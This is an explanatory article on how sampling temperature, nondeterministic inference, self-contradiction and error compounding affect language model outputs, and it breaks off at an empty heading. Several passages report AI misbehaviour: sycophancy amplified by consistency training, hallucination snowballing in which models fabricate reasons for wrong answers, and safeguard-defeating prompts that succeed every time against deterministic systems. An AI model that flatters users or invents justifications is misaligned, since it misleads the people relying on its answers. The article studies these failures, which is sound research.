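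*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) found that temperature had almost no effect on how well models recalled obscure facts. The researchers wrote 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. A model had to answer from memory, and it achieved "complete recall" if it gave every documented answer and no wrong one. The researchers ran four open models, of roughly 30 to 120 billion parameters, at temperatures 0 and 1, changing only the temperature. Complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. The share of outright failures was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower at temperature 0 for three of the models and 0.9 points higher for the fourth.

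The models could have given different answers at the two settings and still reached totals this close. If a model gives both correct dates for Mother Teresa only at temperature 0, and both correct answers to some other question only at temperature 1, its total is unchanged.

*Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models of about 7 billion parameters on medical questions accompanied by relevant text. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference answer. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the scores of three models mostly changed by no more than 0.02. Falcon-7B, the weakest of the four, dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on one set of questions and from 0.45 to 0.39 on the other.

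### Why the results differ

Fastowski and colleagues raised the temperature to 2, while the other three experiments stopped at 1. High temperatures do more damage with a real vocabulary than questions A and B suggest, because thousands of improbable tokens gain probability together. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over 50,000 others. At temperature 2, the right token's probability falls to about 0.02. The even spread exaggerates the effect, but the example shows why a model can be reliable at temperature 1 and incoherent at 2.

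Selecting the questions in advance also made a decline almost certain. The procedure kept questions like A, on which greedy decoding succeeds, and excluded those like B, so accuracy started at or near 100% and had almost no room to rise. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase the chance of a right answer on question B from 0 to 26%, but the experiment couldn't record such gains. Roig kept all the questions, as did Pan and colleagues, so gains and losses could offset each other.

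The selection was reasonable because Fastowski and colleagues wanted to measure how stable a model's answer is when it can already produce the fact. For each question, they recorded a "breaking temperature", the lowest setting at which fewer than half of the ten answers were right. But their result is not an estimate of how much a user would gain by lowering the temperature on ordinary questions. They also capped answers at five tokens, which left almost no room to correct a badly sampled token.

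Model size explains some of the rest. If a small model's probabilities are less concentrated on the right token, sampling is more likely to pick a wrong one. In Roig's data, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had a gap of almost 9 points between its best and worst temperatures, well above the median of 2. But Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a gap of nearly 8, and Falcon-7B was far more sensitive to temperature than other models of its size, so training evidently matters too.

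Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 usually changes a reasonably capable model's accuracy by a couple of points or less. Most of the wrong answers in these experiments would still have been wrong with greedy decoding.

### Repetition loops

Greedy decoding can fail by repeating the same words until the model reaches its length limit. Joshi and colleagues credit Holtzman and colleagues (2020) with showing that beam search, which keeps several high-probability continuations at once, also tends to repeat.

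Suppose a model has begun to repeat a ten-token phrase, and at every step the next token of the phrase has a probability of 0.95 and a token that would break the pattern has 0.05. Greedy decoding never breaks the pattern. At temperature 1, the chance of five more repetitions without a break is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The chance is about 48% at temperature 0.7 and 97% at 0.4. Real loops may be harder to escape, because each repetition adds another example of the pattern to the context and can make the next repetition more likely.

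Roig measured loops by counting replies that reached the maximum output length. This count may include some long replies that weren't loops, but it is strongly related to temperature. The table gives the percentage of such replies for four of the affected models.

| Model | Context in tokens | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.4 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05 | 10.64 | 6.34 | 2.05 |
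| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29 | 12.41 | 11.10 | 8.44 |
| GLM 4.6 | 200,000 | 4.64 | 3.79 | 2.15 | 0.14 |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59 | 1.57 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

For GLM 4.7, loops were 48 times as common at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, the largest ratio in the study. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no loops at any temperature. The worst case was Llama 3.1 8B at 128,000 tokens and temperature 0, where one reply in seven was unusable, too many for a gain of a point or two in accuracy to make up for.

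Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* similarly recommends leaving the temperature at 1 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning.

One alternative is a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. In principle, this could break loops without making the rest of the text more random. Roig suggested it but did not test it. A penalty could also discourage repetition the text needs, such as a name or a line of code.

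### Why temperature 0 still varies

Shared servers can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0 because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer may evaluate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A model's logits come from very long sums, and adding the terms in a different order changes the results slightly. This usually makes no difference because the leading token is far enough ahead. But in an example from Joshi and colleagues, a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and once "butter" is in the text, everything after it may change too.

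The order changes mainly because servers process requests in batches of varying size, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. Each batch combines requests from several users, and the low-level routines that process it, called kernels, may divide up their sums differently depending on its size. That size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which no individual user can see or control. A popular explanation is that graphics chips do many additions in parallel and the parts finish unpredictably, but most kernels return exactly the same result when a program runs them twice on the same input.

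Willison (2025), in a blog entry with the same title, calls the argument convincing. He quotes the company's point that the problem affects servers that run on ordinary processors or on TPUs, Google's AI chips, as well as those that run on graphics chips.

To solve this, the company wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. It had to rewrite three kinds of operation: matrix multiplication, attention (the step in which the network combines information from different parts of the context) and a normalisation step that rescales numbers. When the company ran one prompt 1,000 times, the standard software produced 80 different texts and the batch-invariant version produced one. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in one test.

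Batch-invariant kernels make the output repeatable but not more accurate. For example, if "Sydney" has the highest logit after "The capital of Australia is", they ensure that every user gets the same wrong answer.

The numerical variation can still be large enough to confuse comparisons of models or settings. Roig ran Qwen3 235B at temperature 0 on two servers with the same type of Nvidia chip and measured fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%. The 2.4-point gap is about as large as many of the study's temperature effects. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues (2024) in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages across repeated runs at temperature 0. In that work, final answers, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test, were often much more stable than the wording around them.

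Software updates are another source of variation. DeepSeek V3.1 had a fabrication rate of 14.4% on one set of Roig's servers and 6.4% on another, both at temperature 0 and with 32,000 tokens of context. Roig suspects the rates differed because the versions of the serving software were about two months apart. Joshi and colleagues note that a company may also replace a model without changing its name, and then even perfectly repeatable arithmetic would not preserve the old answers.

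### Does determinism hide uncertainty?

Thinking Machines Lab treats varying output as a bug to fix. Repeatable output lets a developer reproduce a fault that a user reports, or check that a software update has changed nothing. But Joshi and colleagues argue that making repeatable output the default is a mistake, because a language model's answer to a prompt is a probability distribution, and a single fixed output hides most of it.

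Greedy decoding answers Question A correctly and Question B incorrectly, and it gives the same answers on every run. The text doesn't show that the model gave a probability of 0.3 to a different answer to A and a total of 0.5 to other answers to B. Repeated sampling would reveal both splits, and a wrapper can use such variation as a warning sign.

The same applies to safety testing. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous reply to some prompt. A tester who uses greedy decoding will never see the reply if it isn't the top choice. A service that samples at temperature 1 will produce it about 1,000 times in a million runs. Joshi and colleagues conclude that tests based on one deterministic run per prompt underestimate rare but serious failures. They also point out that a prompt that defeats a deterministic system's safeguards will work every time.

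Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means the output is identical on every run. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different outputs stay the same, even if individual outputs differ, so a model that answers "Canberra" in 67% of runs today will also do so in 67% of runs next week. Semantic stability means the meaning stays the same even if the wording varies, as when the museum guide tells one visitor "It opened in 1932" and another "The opening was in 1932". They would prefer systems to aim for distributional reproducibility and semantic stability.

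Their argument is stronger against greedy decoding than against batch-invariant kernels. A program can use such kernels and still sample at temperature 1, recording the seed for each run. Runs with different seeds then show the distribution of replies, and any individual reply can be reproduced exactly by reusing its seed. Repeatable arithmetic should also make the distribution easier to measure, since server load no longer affects it.

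Even with greedy decoding, some of the model's uncertainty can be seen if the software reports probabilities along with the text. Fastowski and colleagues measured the spread of probabilities across the ten most likely tokens at temperature 0. This spread was only a rough guide to whether an answer would survive a higher temperature. Its average correlation with the breaking temperature was −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini.

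### Who can still set the temperature

Users of several leading commercial models can no longer choose the temperature. Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k settings in Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and plans to return an error for them in future model generations. TechDevNotes (2026) dates the change to 21 July 2026. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 in Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore gets neither greedy decoding nor an error, and might not notice that the setting has stopped working. Developers can't use repetition penalties instead, because custom values for frequency and presence penalties cause an error, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page.

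Anthropic has made a similar change. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three sampling settings and warns that some values return an error. On Amazon's cloud service, the earlier Claude Fable 5 requires temperature to be 1 or unset and top-p to be at least 0.99 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. The restriction goes back at least to Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

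Google advises developers who want more consistent output to write explicit rules into the system prompt. Such rules can concentrate the probabilities on fewer replies, but sampling remains random. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware still controls the temperature, the seed and the kernels.

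## Four kinds of self-contradiction

With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, a model returns the same text whenever it receives the same context. It can still contradict itself, because two conflicting statements need not come from the same context. The museum guide could do so in four ways:

- Between repeated answers to one question: two visitors type exactly the same question about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and the guide tells one that it opened in 1932 and the other that it opened in 1930.
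- Within one text: the guide writes that the bridge opened in 1932 and, two paragraphs later, that it was ten years old in 1940.
- Between differently worded versions of a question: the guide answers 1932 to "When did the bridge open?" and 1930 to "What year did the bridge open?"
- Between generating and judging: the guide writes that the bridge opened in 1932, but when someone pastes that sentence into a new conversation and asks whether it is true, the guide says no.

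### What greedy decoding removes

Greedy decoding removes only the conflict between repeated answers, because only there do both outputs come from the same context. Suppose "When did the bridge open?" gives 1932 a probability of 0.8 and 1930 a probability of 0.2, while "What year did the bridge open?" gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If a single draw decides each answer, two answers conflict with these probabilities:

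| Questions asked | Temperature 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| "When did...", twice | 32% | 0% |
| "What year did...", twice | 48% | 0% |
| Each wording once | 56% | 100% |

The first figure is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2. Greedy decoding reduces it to zero by always choosing 1932, although the model still gives 1930 a probability of 0.2. When the wording differs, greedy decoding makes a likely conflict certain, because the most probable answer is different for each wording.

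An experiment with agents shows the same hiding effect. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required combining facts from several passages. The agents could search for documents, retrieve them and submit an answer. Each model attempted each question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all. Mehta also varied the temperature on 20 of the questions, with five runs at each setting, and counted the distinct sequences of actions in those five runs.

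| Model | Sequences, temp. 0 | Sequences, temp. 0.7 | Accuracy, temp. 0 | Accuracy, temp. 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 85% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 85% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 82% | 82% |

At temperature 0, Claude and Gemini took the same steps on every run and were no more accurate. Twenty questions are too few to rule out a small effect. Two different sequences of steps can end in the same answer, so the counts measure variation in behaviour rather than contradiction itself.

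### Repeated answers to one question

Even when repeated answers differ in substance, the model may not be contradicting itself. The question may be ambiguous, so the model interprets it differently in different runs. Or the model may have no preference between the options and have to pick one arbitrarily.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, wrote 175 questions intended to exclude both explanations. Examples include whether it's fine to drive home after four beers in two hours, and whether someone who finds a lost wallet may keep the cash and post the wallet back. They put each question to a model 20 times at temperature 1. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the 20 responses into groups, separating responses only when no single agent could sincerely hold both positions. A model that always declined, or always said it had no preference,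 would count as holding one position.

They measured the spread of the responses by their entropy:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of responses in group $k$. If all 20 responses agree, $H$ is 0. It is about 0.20 when one response conflicts with the other 19, and 0.69 when the responses split evenly between two positions.

Sixteen unmodified models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. All 20 responses took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. These low rates apply to questions with clear answers, many of them on subjects that post-training probably covers. They are weak evidence about how models handle obscure facts, such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

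Graham and colleagues also tested narrow finetunes (models trained further on one narrow kind of data), all based on GPT-4.1. Their average spread was 0.10 to 0.85 higher than that of the unmodified models. When asked 20 times to describe itself, a finetune trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. Sampling was random in both cases, so the extra contradictions came from how the further training changed the probabilities.

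It is less clear what the training damaged. The insecure-code model also scored 16 percentage points lower on a school mathematics test, so some of its contradictions may reflect a general loss of ability. But most of the finetuned models contradicted themselves more without losing mathematical ability. For two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored consistency to roughly the original level.

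### Contradictions within one text

Long stories give a model many chances to contradict itself. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 prompts for *Lost in Stories*, each requesting a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. In one resulting story, a patient is Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card.

An automated checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini looked for pairs of conflicting passages. It found 0.11 errors per 10,000 words in stories written by GPT-5 with reasoning, or about one error in every eleven stories. The rate was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.4 for MiniMax-M1, an open-weight model. All these models are now at least a generation old.

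The true rates are probably higher than the reported ones. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories, the checker found 55% of them, and about 88% of the passages it flagged were real errors. If it performs equally well on ordinary stories, the true rates are about 1.6 times those reported. Human readers would be a poor substitute, since two professional novelists found only 17% of the planted errors. The checker can't distinguish mistakes from deliberate twists.

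The conflicting passages are often far apart. On average, contradictions about geography came 31% of a story's length after the original fact, compared with less than 5% for slips in narrative viewpoint. A wrapper that compares neighbouring paragraphs might catch a slip in viewpoint but would miss most contradictions about geography.

Random draws may cause some of these errors. In stories by two Qwen3 models, average entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest checking passages where entropy is high. However, names, dates and numbers are probably harder to predict than ordinary prose even when they are right, so a fairer comparison would use correct passages of the same kind. Greedy decoding would prevent an error only where the consistent continuation ranked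 first. Consistency within a text is not always a good sign either, since a model can achieve it by generating claims that support its own early mistake.

### The same question in different words

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. It used deterministic decoding so that random draws could not explain differences between a model's answers. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question, and two automated checks discarded any that changed its meaning. In a sample of about 1,250 pairs, human annotators agreed with the checks 92% to 98% of the time.

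Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions changed much more. With GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, taking the most common result across all wordings lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Yet that result differed from the result for the original wording on 22% of questions, and 40% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. Across all models and tests, up to 47% of sets did.

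These figures are an imperfect measure of contradiction. Faghih and colleagues graded factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a correct answer and an abstention count as a conflict even though they don't contradict each other. Two different wrong dates do contradict each other, but they aren't counted because both are graded incorrect.

The newest models in that study came from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 families, and later models may do better. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Every model gave the same verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, though with so few pairs the margin of error is about 20 points. Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three ways each, for example neutrally, with the offer of a tip, and with a threat.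 Every unmodified model kept to one position on at least 17 questions. Many of the questions were about well-known misconceptions, such as whether lightning can strike the same place twice, so they were probably easier than SimpleQA's.

Logically related questions can be harder to answer consistently than paraphrases. If a model gives a claim a 70% chance of being true, it should give it a 30% chance of being false. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the sum of these two probabilities was further from 1 than the answers to paraphrases were from each other. Many pairs still added up to exactly 1, including 210 of a Llama model's 288 pairs when the prompt included evidence about the claim.

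Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for conflicts across many questions at once. They took every pair in a set of dated items or American places and asked 12 models which item came first, or which place lay further east or north. They drew each answer about time as an arrow from the earlier item to the later. If a model's answers put A before B, B before C, and C before A, the arrows form a loop, and no timeline can satisfy all three. The inconsistency score is roughly the percentage of arrows that point backwards in the best order the researchers could find.

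DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10% on three sets of 20 dated items, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 24% to 27%, where higher scores mean less consistency. Large models were not always consistent, though, and Qwen3-235B scored about 75% on American cities. Lin and colleagues ran the smaller models with default settings, so random sampling may account for some of the loops.

### Generating and judging

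Many wrappers ask a model to check its own work, which assumes that it applies the same standard when checking as when writing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this assumption on ten models, using 491 concepts from fields such as medicine and finance. They asked each model to write something to a specification, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked it in a separate prompt whether its output met the specification. The study had 12 kinds of test and 3,951 test instances. The table gives average agreement for six of the yes/no tests, on which guessing would give 50%.

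| What the model had to write | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A valid example of a concept | 94% |
| A wrong answer with a wrong explanation | 90% |
| A right answer with a right explanation | 83% |
| An invalid example of a concept | 83% |
| A list of valid examples | 80% |
| A right answer with an incomplete explanation | 46% |

In one failure, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line at a football stadium and listed its attributes, including being clearly marked and strategically important. The model then denied that the line had all the listed attributes.

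Sampling noise explains little of this disagreement. Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 of the instances five times each, and on average 92% of an instance's runs gave its most common outcome. When that outcome was disagreement, the average was 88%. Greedy decoding would therefore leave most of the conflicts in place.

Identifying which role failed is harder, because a model asked to write an incomplete explanation may write a complete one by mistake and then judge it accurately. The yes/no tests are also biased, because the consistent verdict was always "yes" and a model that approved everything would have scored 100%.

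*Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) describes cases in which removing a word from the context changed a model's prediction, but the model, when asked, judged that removing the word would make no difference. Such cases occurred with every model and dataset tested. Human annotators agreed with the model that 87% of a sample of these words were superfluous. The model's judgments were therefore mostly reasonable about which words ought to matter, but wrong about which words actually changed its output.

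### Consistent answers can be wrong

Lin and colleagues point out that a model could place every country at the North Pole and still be perfectly consistent. They also tried to repair inconsistent answers with an external program that reversed arrows until no loops remained, then drew a map. GPT-4o's repaired map of the American states resembled the real one. The repaired map from Qwen2-7B, a small model, was also consistent, but it placed the states almost at random.

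Consistency is still some evidence of truth. In Mehta's main experiment, accuracy was 82% to 87%, depending on the model, on questions where a model's ten runs contained at most two distinct sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where they contained four or more. Much of this gap arises because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and right answers.

The relationship looked very different on hard questions, which Mehta defined as those the four models together got right less than 40% of the time. Models behaved consistently in 61 cases on these questions, and automatic scoring marked 52 of them wrong. About 30% of those were scoring artefacts, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 genuine errors, or 60% of the consistent cases. The rate is high partly because hard questions were defined as ones these models usually got wrong. Over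 all 200 questions, each model was consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10%, before any correction for artefacts. Methods that take a vote among answers, or abstain when answers disagree, would miss most of these errors.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat a set of medical mistakes that clinicians had validated. Within a single model, however, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes. The comparison between models involved only about nine of them. The bias towards "yes" may also have contributed, because a model that approves its own output too readily would look consistent on these tests and might also overlook gaps in medical advice.

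### Training answers to agree

Ordinary training does not directly require a model's answers to agree with one another. When developers train a model on example responses, they adjust its weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $D$ is a set of prompts $x$ with their responses $y$. Each term involves one prompt and one response. If the data contain "When did the bridge open?" with the answer 1932, but not "What year did the bridge open?", the sum does not depend on how the model answers the second question. Reinforcement learning usually has the same structure, because it rewards each response separately. What the model learns from one wording often carries over to another, but nothing in the objective guarantees it.

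Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training on groups of responses instead. They define a consistency function $\phi$ that compares the answers to related prompts, for instance by giving 0 if the answers are compatible and −1 if they conflict. Training would then raise its average value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\;y_2\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_2)}\big[\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)\big]$$

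For the two wordings of the bridge question, this average is −0.56 at temperature 1, because the answers conflict 56% of the time. The same method could apply to the gap between generating and judging, with $\phi$ comparing a model's behaviour to its own description or evaluation of that behaviour.

A model could reach a perfect score by answering 1930 to both wordings, or by never giving a date. Pres and colleagues therefore want developers to combine the consistency objective with ordinary training on correct and helpful responses. They acknowledge that too much consistency could make a model rigid where it should adapt to context. They also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training amplified sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in models built for the experiment. Their paper draws on many narrower methods to argue for general consistency training, but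 it does not show experimentally that such training works.

Pres and colleagues doubt that prompt engineering or curated data can fix these failures while training still treats each response separately. If they are right, a wrapper can catch individual contradictions but will not remove their source. However, they also hold that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than producing answers that do, which gives some support to external checks. A wrapper could ask the model both wordings of the bridge question and withhold the answer when the dates differ. It would have to repeat this for every new question and could compare only the wordings it tried. The comparison also would not show whether 1932 or 1930 was right.

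## Do errors compound as a text gets longer?

The museum guide needs only one sentence to date a bridge, but people also use language models to write long reports, proofs and programs, in which one wrong token may spoil everything after it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued at a New York University seminar in September 2025 that this makes autoregressive models "doomed". According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he described the problem in his slides as unfixable without a major redesign. He had made the same argument in 2023, and it has been influential since.

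### LeCun's argument

The argument supposes that each new token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. It also supposes that errors are independent, so the risk is the same whatever came before, and that no later token can bring the text back. A text of $n$ tokens is then correct only if every token avoids an error:

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
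|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more optimistic lesson from the same formula. If each step is 99% reliable, the chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, this takes about 693 steps. Improving the reliability of each step by less than one percentage point therefore allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

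The algebra is correct, so whether the conclusion holds depends on the assumptions. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun called independence a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might instead correct itself.

LeCun's argument for exponential decay does not require errors to be independent. Let $h_t$ be the chance of an error at token $t$ when every earlier token was right. By the chain rule, the chance of a text with no errors is $(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$, however strongly the errors depend on one another. Any further errors that the first one causes don't affect this chance, because the text already contains an error. The argument needs only that $h_t$ stays above some fixed positive level and that errors are permanent.

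An average error rate can also mislead, because some texts are riskier than others. Suppose the model never errs on half of all prompts and has a 2% risk of error per token on the other half. The average risk at the first token is 1%, but 57% of 100-token texts are correct, compared with 37% if every prompt carried a 1% risk per token. The share of correct texts never falls below half, however long the texts get.

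### Few tokens carry most of the risk

In "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932", the year is much easier to get wrong than the word "in". Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore separate key tokens, which depend on distant context or outside knowledge, from the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key tokens, the formula becomes

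$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

A 1,000-token text might have 10 key tokens that each carry a 1% risk of error and 990 others that each carry a 0.001% risk. The chance that the whole text is correct is then 0.90 × 0.99, or about 90%. If every token carried a 1% risk, that chance would be 0.004%.

The improvement comes from the lower total risk, not from its uneven distribution. The expected number of errors in this text is 0.11, with 0.10 coming from the key tokens. Spreading the same total evenly over all 1,000 tokens would also leave about 90% of such texts correct. The effect of length therefore depends mainly on how the number of key tokens grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it grows more slowly than the text and may even level off, because a book-length argument still depends on a limited number of decisions. If it levels off, and the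 risk on other tokens shrinks towards zero fast enough, extra length eventually adds almost no risk.

This is still a hypothesis. Arbuzov and colleagues mainly cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues (2024), who found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the chance that a text is correct still decays exponentially, only more slowly. At the error rates above, 40% of 1,000-token texts would be correct, but only 0.01% of 10,000-token texts. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

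There is better evidence that error rates differ within a task. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps at temperature 0, without "thinking". At each step the model had to number a record, add two integers, copy a code and report whether the code had appeared before. It numbered all 8,000 records correctly across 20 runs. Its risk of a first error on the sums and copied codes stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step. For reporting repeats, that risk rose from 0.19% in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. Part of the rise came from the design, since a code could reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in the task. No single value of $e$ fits all of these results.

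### When a text can recover

LeCun's formula treats every mistake as permanent, yet a model can write "no, sorry, Canberra". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, a post on a Stanford website, proposes comparing the formula with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Let $e$ be the chance per step of leaving the track and $r$ the chance per step of returning to it. A text that starts on track is still, or again, on track after $n$ steps with probability

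$$P_n=\frac{r}{e+r}+\frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

The second term approaches zero as $n$ grows. With a 1% error rate and a 20% recovery rate, the probability settles at 0.20/0.21, or about 95%, and is very close to that value after 20 steps. The table keeps the error rate at 1% and varies the recovery rate.

| Recovery rate per step | On track after 100 steps | On track after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
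| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

These figures give the chance that the text is on track at the end, which is what matters in a calculation if someone will use only the final answer. LeCun asked about the chance of making no errors at all, which is still 0.004% over 1,000 steps. That chance matters if the museum prints a leaflet written by the guide, because a false date on page 1 misleads readers even if page 2 is accurate.

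In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) derives an exponential decline in the probability that a text is acceptable, without assuming that errors are independent. A generated text counts as acceptable while its distance from a reference text stays within a tolerance. Majumdar assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error and that, while the text is acceptable, each step carries at least some fixed risk $\varepsilon$ of an error large enough to exceed the tolerance. The probability that a text of length $L$ is acceptable is then at most $\gamma(L)\,e^{-\varepsilon L}$, where $\gamma(L)$ is at most 1 and gets smaller as past errors make later ones more likely.

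The theorem therefore assumes much of what LeCun's critics dispute. It doesn't cover a calculation that goes wrong and is later corrected, or a text in which the risk of error falls towards zero once the key decisions are made.

Majumdar expects $\gamma(L)$ to shrink faster for poetry than for code, because a line of code depends mostly on nearby lines, while rhyme and tone link distant parts of a poem. The supporting measurements cover sequences of only 32 tokens, so they are weak evidence about long programs. In this framework, a perfect checker that repairs the text at intervals would raise $\gamma(L)$, though never above 1, and would slow the decline without stopping it.

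Miranda is more hopeful about systems that include a verifier. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, rejects an invalid step, and the system can then go back and try another. An invalid step therefore doesn't ruin the whole proof, although a valid step can still lead to a dead end. Miranda proposes testing whether LeCun's formula or the recovery model better fits real success rates as outputs get longer, but reports no results.

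Without an outside check, recovery may be much less reliable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a comparison of three older models. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly and fixed only 16.7%. If neither model changed any right answers to wrong ones, those corrections would raise their accuracy to about 75% and 95%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to find. The correction rates are per wrong answer, not per step, so they are not values of $r$.

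Recovery also depends on what else is in the context. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that two reasoning models checked their work less often when the prompt contained a lot of extra text. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of reasoning the models had written under those conditions, accuracy improved. It improved more when they also removed the extra text.

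### Snowballing

After making a mistake, a model can also produce text that justifies it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed this with ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, both now several generations old. They wrote 500 questions of each of three types: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities.

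ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time. Questions like these generally have to be worked out, so the first word was often little better than a guess. ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 answered 17% correctly. The models then gave false reasons for their wrong answers. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677, which is prime, was not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745.

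The researchers showed each model these false claims again in a new conversation. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, including the claim that 13 divides 9677. Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for this pattern, in which a model with a wrong answer already in its context produces further falsehoods that it would reject when shown them separately. The rejection rates may somewhat overstate how well the models recognize errors, because every claim in this check was false and a model inclined to answer "no" would have done well without knowing much.

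The main experiments used greedy decoding, and error rates stayed about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Prompting the models to think step by step before answering helped much more. Error rates fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. Snowballing was still common in the remaining failures, because a mistake in the reasoning could now lead to further errors, as a wrong first word had before.

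### Self-conditioning

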